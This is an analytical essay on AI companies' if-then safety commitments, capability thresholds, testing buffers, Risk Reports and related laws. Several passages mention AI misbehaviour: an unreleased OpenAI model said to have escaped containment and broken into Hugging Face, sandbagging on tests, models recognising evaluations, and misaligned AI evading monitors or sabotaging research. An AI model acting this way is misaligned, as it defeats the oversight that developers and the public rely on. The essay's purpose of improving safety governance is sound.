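Karnofsky's list is a starting point, based on conversations with experts and rough estimates of damage. When he wrote it, no in-depth public analysis supported any of its six items.

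### Does it help to decide early?

Karnofsky and Painter both see if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about how likely dangerous AI abilities are. Someone who thinks such an ability is close can expect safeguards soon. Painter argues that someone who thinks it is distant or imaginary shouldn't object, because if they are right, the commitment never requires safeguards.

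This is a good argument for a commitment with no buffer. With a buffer, a company acts before the danger begins, so it may pay for safeguards against a danger that never arrives. If a sceptic expects models to stop improving at half the danger level, a trigger at a fifth of that level would still make the sceptic's company pay for all the safeguards. The earlier the trigger, the more the two sides have to agree about the odds. Karnofsky acknowledged that those who think the danger is huge and close may not be satisfied either, because testers can never completely rule out that a model has an ability they missed.

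A commitment also gives a company a reason to prepare before the need is urgent. Painter says leaders tend to see the teams that build more capable models as "the lifeblood of our organization" and to see security and safety work as nice to have. Once the company has promised not to pass a certain point without better security, poor security could delay its next model, so its leaders have a commercial reason to hire security staff. Painter has seen such policies lead companies to hire more people. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic said that its security, misuse and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3.

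METR helped invent these commitments and Anthropic was the first company to adopt them, so neither is a neutral source. Their accounts are still plausible, but small companies may not be able to prepare this way. Someone told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking a whole team of 30 people off its research.

People also hope that deciding early will protect a company's judgement from commercial pressure. But a company that promises to delay a dangerous model must still decide whether its model is dangerous, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a weapon, and staff who want to release a model can argue for a long time about what "meaningfully" means. A limit eval leaves less to argue about, which is one reason Karnofsky wants companies to describe one for every tripwire.

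### How early a company has to act

A company that waits until a test shows clear danger will have its safeguards ready too late. It tests only at intervals, and safeguards take time to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger and the company does nothing until the next test. Let *i* be the number of months between tests and *m* the number of months it takes to install the safeguards. If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^((i + m)/d) before the safeguards are in place. To be protected in time, the company has to set its trigger so that

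trigger ≤ danger level ÷ 2^((i + m)/d)

One measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. If a company tests every three months and needs six months to install safeguards, up to nine months, or two and a half doublings, can pass between a model crossing the trigger and the safeguards being in place. The time horizon grows about 5.7-fold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at about 18% of the danger level. METR (2026) gives a slower doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would allow a trigger at 41%.

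| Ability doubles every | Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Growth before safeguards are ready | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 5.7-fold | 18% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 41% |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10.1-fold | 10% |
| 3.6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 3.8-fold | 26% |
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 1 month | 2.2-fold | 46% |

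Anthropic once lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. At the current pace, the company in this example would have to lower its trigger from 18% to 10% if it did the same. Testing every month would let it raise the trigger to 26%. It would gain much more by building safeguards in advance, so that it could install them within a month of the alarm.

The formula assumes that the company keeps developing more capable models while it installs safeguards. If it stops development as soon as a model reaches the trigger, the buffer only has to cover progress between tests, and the trigger can rise to 56%. A company that won't promise to stop therefore needs a much larger buffer. Some buffer is useful even during a pause, because people may find better ways to prompt a finished model or give it better tools.

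Steady doubling is also an assumption. In January 2026, METR's longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting that month that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. That release raised the estimate 2.4-fold, as much as the whole buffer in the seven-month row of the table. Progress could speed up further if models take over more AI research, and *d* would then shrink while the company was still installing its safeguards.

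Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Models found it much easier to move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty was much closer to what the usual method assumes. A doubling time measured on one part of the scale can therefore mislead a company about another part.

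METR's time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure how well a model advises someone planning a poisoning. A company would need to estimate separately how fast each dangerous capability is growing, and for most of them nobody has trend data covering as long a period as METR's.

### When the test is wrong

If a test shows only half of a model's true ability, the company has to halve the trigger again, from 18% to about 9%. At the current pace, the underestimate shortens the warning by 3.6 months.

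METR's trend shows how large such errors can be. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the 18% trigger only to between 15% and 21%. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizons were 2.3 times the measured ones, the trigger would have to fall to about 8%.

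A single result can be even less certain. Cotra reports that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate, so measurement error alone could use up nearly all of a 5.7-fold buffer. One reason for the wide range is that, as of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. A cautious company would compare the top of the range with its trigger and accept more false alarms as a result.

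In *The Checklist*, Bowman explains that the main purpose of a buffer is to keep a company from training a model under moderate security and then discovering that it needed much better protection. He hoped that better forecasts would let companies set the buffer more scientifically, with less guesswork, and sometimes make it smaller.

### Four ways to get a commitment wrong

Bowman lists four mistakes that a company can make when it writes a commitment:

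- If it is too lax, the company takes unacceptable risks.
- If it is too strict, it causes a pause that is clearly unnecessary, which is very costly and damages the company's credibility.
- If it is too vague, outsiders trust it less and other companies learn little from it.
- If it is too detailed too early, the company may misjudge where the important work lies and commit itself to expensive busywork.

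A company that is unsure how fast ability will grow may set its trigger too high or too low. If it expects ability to double every seven months, it might set the trigger at 41% of the danger level. If ability actually doubles every 3.6 months, a model will go from the trigger to the danger level in less than five months, but the company may need nine to respond. If the company sets the trigger at 18% and ability doubles only every seven months, the model will reach the trigger more than 17 months before the danger level. The company may then spend most of a year restricting a model that didn't yet need it. Nobody can be sure in advance which mistake they are making, so a sensible choice depends on which one would do more harm.

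A policy passes the LeCun Test if it would still work under a leader who thinks the danger is nonsense. This is mostly a test for vagueness. Bowman compares a good policy to a common cybersecurity standard, which gives some real protection even to an organisation that follows it without expecting an attack.

Karnofsky's example wouldn't pass as he wrote it, which is understandable in a primer. A sceptical leader could give the model a short quiz, hire weak attackers to test the filters, and conclude that a determined person would "reliably fail" to get help. In a stricter version, an outside laboratory might give the model to thirty novices, and the company would restrict access if three or more of them finished a specified set of harmless tasks. The plan would also specify who would try to break the filters and for how long. The sceptic could still cheat, but others would notice more easily.

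The stricter version is also much easier to get wrong. Thirty novices may be too few to detect a real effect, and next year's most dangerous use of a model may involve different tasks. The LeCun Test encourages companies to be specific, which is risky while nobody knows much about the danger.

### Have we already passed the thresholds?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, describes a promise people might have made in 2020 to pause development if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, pretended to be aligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had "some degree of agentic capabilities". AI models have since done or nearly done all of these things, and development has continued. The essay proposes that companies act as if they had made the promise, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have fully installed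 them.

No company made this promise, and whoever chose the conditions already knew what AI had done since 2020. People at the time might have chosen other conditions, including some that no model has met. The condition about agents also fails Karnofsky's criteria. Software that can carry out multi-step tasks is useful in many ways, and the condition specifies neither how it could cause great harm nor a safeguard that would prevent that harm.

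The conditions about deception are harder to dismiss, because a model that pretends to be aligned can mislead the people who test it, and every other commitment relies on those tests. The essay also argues that a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty, and the same reasoning justifies a buffer.

Its deeper concern is that people get used to each new ability as it arrives and then decide that the old threshold was too low. They may be right, because they know more by then, or they may be making excuses. A company could make it easier to tell which by publishing the reason for each threshold and the evidence that would justify moving it. For example, it might say that it will raise a biology threshold only if a trial shows that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. If it later raises the threshold because a rival has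 released a similar model, outsiders can see that its reason has changed.

### Can anyone choose the safeguards years ahead?

Another objection is that nobody understands future models well enough to choose the right safeguards for them. Karnofsky (2024) accepts much of this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. People who assess AI have to consider many possible harms from systems that don't exist yet, without past cases to learn from, whereas those who assess a nuclear plant study a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. He thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades.

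He concludes that companies should treat commitments like products, releasing an early version and improving it. Critics who complain that the early versions lack rigour would do better to check how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it has listed as open. By that standard, companies weren't doing especially well in December 2024, when he found few public updates.

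Early release works best where mistakes become visible quickly. People try to get past misuse filters all the time, so a company soon learns when one is weak. But a thief who copies a model's weights may leave no sign, and protection against a rare catastrophe can look adequate for years whether or not it works. Early release also suits companies better than governments, because every change to a law can start a new political fight. Karnofsky suggests that lawmakers set broad requirements, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies.

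The objection is weakest for safeguards that work against many dangers. Strong protection for model weights matters whether a thief wants to use them for a weapon, a cyberattack or AI research, and it may help against dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also takes a long time to build, so a company that waits until it fully understands the threat will probably start too late.

### Promising a procedure

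A company that can't yet specify the right safeguards can promise how it will choose them. Bowman expected Anthropic to make this kind of commitment at ASL-4 by promising a safety case. Google DeepMind's first framework partly took this approach. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, it described dangerous abilities and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

A procedure can stay useful when the details change, which makes it less likely to be too detailed or too strict. But a company can follow every step and still approve a dangerous model. Whether the procedure prevents this depends heavily on who makes the decision and what happens if they can't agree. The company has a reason to produce good evidence if it can't release the model without approval, because delay costs it money. If release goes ahead unless someone objects, the company gains by producing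 as little evidence as possible.

Anthropic's 2026 policy, which includes Risk Reports and a public roadmap, relies more on procedure than earlier versions did. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company can make specific promises about misuse filters and the security of its weights, which engineers understand fairly well, and promise a procedure for dangers such as a model that sabotages its developers' research. The procedure adds time, which should be counted in *m*. If staff take two months to write a safety case and reviewers take another month to check it, the time from the alarm to finished safeguards grows from six months to nine. With tests every three months and ability doubling every 3.6 months, the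 trigger falls from 18% of the danger level to 10%.

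## What companies' safety frameworks contain, part by part

The frameworks in force in late 2026 mix specific promises with procedures. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in effect since 8 July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been in its second version since April 2025. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

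METR compared twelve companies' policies and found the same parts recurring: capability thresholds, protections for deployment and for model weights, conditions for stopping, rules on testing, arrangements for accountability, and a process for updates. A promise in any of these parts is stronger if it has a measurable condition, a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a fallback in case the company can't keep it, but few promises have all four.

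### The dangers covered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories" of danger that the company tests for and prepares safeguards against: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria. It must have a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the AI ability behind it. The harm must be severe, it must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

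OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" much more loosely, as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning. Only OpenAI's figures could settle a disagreement about whether a particular scenario qualifies.

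| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One threshold, shared with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study | Shared threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | High and Critical | Two thresholds |
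| Misaligned AI | Threshold | Under study | Exploratory approach |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold |

Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold, although the company has revised it since Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. The policy does have the only full threshold for misaligned AI. A system crosses that threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the threshold will apply first to AI used inside AI companies, where it could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

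The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to dangers that people can name and measure. A danger that fails any one of the five criteria gets no threshold, however bad it might be. OpenAI's "research categories", which include a model's ability to copy itself and its tendency to undermine safeguards, partly address this objection. OpenAI promises to study these and develop tests for them. But for most of them it lists only a "potential response", so a worrying result doesn't clearly oblige the company to do anything.

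### Capability thresholds

The most exact thresholds concern AI research. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is met when a model produces an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and AI progress continues at that speed for several months. Anyone with the company's internal records could check this, but only late. If "several months" means three, the company will have gone through about three new generations before it can confirm that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore adds an early indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is much vaguer.

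Anthropic's research threshold can also be crossed in two ways. One is that its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling is measured against the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total increase. A year at double speed would fit in two years of such progress, for an 81-fold increase.

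The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. This allows the company to act before the acceleration happens, but outsiders can't check an expectation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

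Thresholds for weapons are less exact. Anthropic's lower threshold covers AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold depends on the word "meaningful", but it sets a fixed baseline, a person with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each new model with last year's and find only a small increase in danger every time. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon also has a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI of 2023.

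### When and how companies test

Companies publish much less about their tests than about their thresholds, though a threshold is of little use without a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI gives no details of its capability tests. OpenAI intends to run automated tests often enough to keep up with its releases and to check them with "periodic deeper dives", but doesn't say how often it will do these.

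Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. This lets staff use the best test available at the time, but it also lets them choose a test after seeing how the model performs. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to test at set intervals of computing power or time. The main timetable is now for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

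A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report appears, the last one can be about seven months out of date. If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, the time horizon grows almost fourfold in that period. To reduce this delay, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination.

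OpenAI is more specific about sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it can look for a test that brings out the model's real ability or, failing that, assume a cautious upper limit on how well the model would have done. The second option gives staff a way to proceed when they can't get a reliable result, which companies' testing rules often lack.

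A safety rule can be measurable and still weak. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework required the models it deployed to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. Anyone who runs the test can check this, but a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass.

### Safeguards and the security of weights

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases any High model. If a model is good at hacking, OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company, because the model might get around the systems that monitor it. OpenAI has since set out its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). According to the document, researchers first contain models in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. Staff then test a model's alignment and watch it closely during internal use, and add protections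 against large-scale misuse when it goes to customers.

Anthropic commits to making its filters against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it built for ASL-3. Staff can check this by testing the old and new filters against the same attacks. For AI that automates research, by contrast, Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but it could lead a careless industry and still be unsafe.

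The most precise safeguard OpenAI has announced is not yet in its framework. After one of its unreleased models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began using classifiers that examine every token (the small units of text a model processes). Constantin reports that the classifiers should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires them for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

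Anthropic's policy mixes strong and weak wording on the security of weights, sometimes in the same row of its main table, which lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that companies protect their weights at roughly level 4 of RAND's five security levels, which should stop most hacking by leading states. It also wants controls that would prevent even a chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to run "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security, log all important AI development work, and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. Most of this plan describes work to be done rather than a result to be reached, so Anthropic could finish every security project without making its weights safe.

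### Conditions for stopping

OpenAI's wording is more forceful. If a model reaches a Critical threshold in any tracked category, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read by itself, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, so OpenAI would presumably have to put them in place as well. The commitment would be clearer if the halt lasted until someone had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

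Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has good safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures before going on.

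Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when people would most want a company to have a rule. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, so it isn't obliged to pause even if that would be the right thing to do.

### Who decides, and who can object

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the descriptions of each threat and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's commercial success, can accept or reject these recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

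Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions on development and deployment, checks major contracts against the policy, handles reports of violations, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. For each Risk Report, the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

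This differs from the arrangement Bowman described in 2024, in which the board had the final say. The board and the trust still have to approve a Risk Report in one case, when Anthropic's reasons for going ahead rest heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible there because a company can use that argument to justify almost anything if its rivals are reckless enough. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

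Anthropic employees have several ways to object. They can anonymously report a possible violation to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work for the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board gets an update every quarter. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules make it harder to hide a bad decision, but none of them lets an employee block one.

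If a sceptical chief executive had to apply Anthropic's rules, as in Bowman's LeCun Test, the rules would probably make that person's conduct visible to many people. But the chief executive would be one of the two people who judge whether an argument for safety is "strong", and would help propose changes to the policy. Much would depend on the other judge and on the board.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

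Anthropic introduced its Roadmap in February 2026 to keep up the pressure to prepare that earlier commitments had put on its staff. The Roadmap contains goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. All full-time employees can read it, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic reports when it has met a goal and then sets new ones.

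Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records an especially good example of a roadmap goal. In February 2026 the company promised to find ways past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it would judge success by a written comparison, and expressed "moderate confidence" because this was a research problem. Staff then built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early.

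By contrast, another of the original goals was to launch the moonshot security projects, and Anthropic announced in April that it had done so. A company can launch a project without learning or protecting anything, and Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the work itself.

Even the red-teaming goal has a weakness, because Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and graded the result. Anthropic can also change its goals, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't meet it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle, but he still expects the Roadmap and the Risk Reports to influence what Anthropic does.

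### How a Risk Report works

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must cover every model it has released, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as one of these. For each threat, Anthropic presents its evidence and safeguards, estimates the remaining danger, and says whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. It reviews what has changed since the last report, including safeguards it altered and Roadmap goals it missed.

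The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight main claims, so a reader can see what its conclusion depends on. One is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model in all situations is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, a review of how Anthropic trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. Another main claim is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

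Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of prevention. If every model with hidden misalignment tried to cause a catastrophe, the chance that one would succeed would be 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Halving the chance of hidden misalignment would halve this figure, and so would raising the chance of prevention to 80%. Anthropic states both chances in words, so readers can't do this calculation with its own estimates, but they can still see from the structure where better evidence would help most. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the assessment by Claude itself.

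### Outside review

Anthropic must get a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

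These are strong terms, but they apply in narrow circumstances. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's announcement of 10 November brings them into effect. The company said it had met the research threshold because of its overall progress, but the rule on outside review applies to a Risk Report that covers a particular model above the threshold. The review also comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. By the time they comment, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to finish reviews before the board sees the report, and says it may require this later.

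The company also promises to hire an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

Both companies have recently gone further than their frameworks require. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who should have access similar to an employee's, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Outsiders who can talk to staff and see how a system works may notice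 problems that nobody mentions in a report. But version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement without changing its policy.

### Publication and amendment

Anthropic has to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, so readers at least know that something is missing, and it aims to give a brief reason. OpenAI's promise about its research categories is weaker, since it will share summaries of its findings "where feasible" and doesn't say who decides that.

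At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. This doesn't guarantee outsiders any time to object before a change takes effect, and Anthropic can loosen a commitment by the same process it uses to tighten one. OpenAI's rule is less definite, since it has the company review its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant.

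### One entry filled in: cyber capability

A complete entry for one danger would connect all these parts. The table below uses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as an example. The middle column paraphrases what OpenAI published in 2025, and the right-hand column gives invented details that could fill the gaps.

| Part | OpenAI's published text | Invented addition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | One attacker could use the model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own | |
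| Threshold | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | |
| Test | Blank | Outside specialists build ten well-protected networks with no planted flaws, and the model attacks each of them ten times with its filters off |
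| Result that triggers action | Blank | The model takes over any one of the networks, even once |
| Deadline | Blank | Staff stop training within 24 hours |
| Safeguards during training | Blank | The model has no route to the internet, and a monitor checks everything it does and raises an alert within 30 minutes |
| Security of weights | Blank | RAND level 4; an outside team tries to steal a dummy copy and fails |
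| Safeguards before release | Blank | Only vetted defenders can use the most dangerous abilities; specialists spend 1,000 hours trying to get past the filters and fail |
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, and the board committee oversees | |
| Fallback | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stay halted until an outside reviewer confirms that the safeguards work |

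The threshold concerns "many" systems, so the invented trigger of a single network leaves a buffer. The numbers could be wrong, since ten networks may be too few and a company might need to stop sooner than 24 hours after a bad result. But stating them would let readers dispute them and let outsiders check whether the company had done what it said.

OpenAI describes safeguards for the High threshold, and a Critical model would presumably need at least those. OpenAI doesn't say what additional safeguards a Critical model would need. The critique of the 2025 framework had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified its response to such a model.

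In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted on that possibility, which was a more cautious trigger than its written threshold. From that day, its new monitoring covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* followed on 18 August and set out further plans for monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It released the model two days later and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

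The release came only 27 days after the first announcement. In that time, staff had to work out much of what a complete entry would have settled in advance, while the model was already finished and rivals kept working.

OpenAI may add another approval step to the next version of its safety framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply during training, for which the 2025 text offers little besides the instruction to halt.

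### What the law requires

Illinois has joined California, New York and the European Union in regulating companies' frameworks. Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under its AI Act.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework and follow it | The attorney general can seek fines; no compulsory audit |
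| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Publish a framework | The state can impose fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Meet duties similar to California's | Independent auditors every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office; outside evaluators also test models in most cases |

California's law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks have to explain how they:

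- use recognised standards and good practice;
- set thresholds for catastrophic risk and test whether a model has reached them;
- choose safeguards, and check them before release or extensive internal use;
- use outside assessors;
- protect unreleased weights;
- respond to serious incidents;
- make sure that staff follow these processes;
- handle the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight;
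- decide when to update the framework.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will also apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Until those audits begin in 2028, no American state will require an outsider to confirm that a company has followed its framework.

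The European code is more detailed about the decision to proceed. A company that signs it must define tiers of risk, say which safeguards each tier needs, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, but it may proceed only if it judges that they are. This is a stronger condition than California's duty to describe a process.

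Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the four dangers named in European rules, including manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't track. Anthropic also says it will address legal requirements separately where they go beyond its RSP or differ from it. Separate documents may be clearer, but they also allow a company to make its ambitious promises separately from its legally binding ones.

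A legal duty to follow a published framework gives a company a reason to promise less. A regulator can fine a company for taking three days to stop training if it committed to stopping within 24 hours of a certain test result, but will struggle to prove that it broke the law if it only promised to "take appropriate measures". California's law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards, so a weak framework can comply as long as it covers every required topic.

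Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, giving embedded evaluators a role, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. The value of an audit will depend on what auditors are allowed to judge. An auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with its own framework could catch a missed deadline, but would have nothing to check for the blank cells in the cyber entry.

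## What expert surveys and scorecards find

An omission from a framework is serious only if the missing item should have been there. Researchers have surveyed experts since 2023 on what AI companies should do, and several groups now grade companies against lists of good practice.

### What experts agreed on

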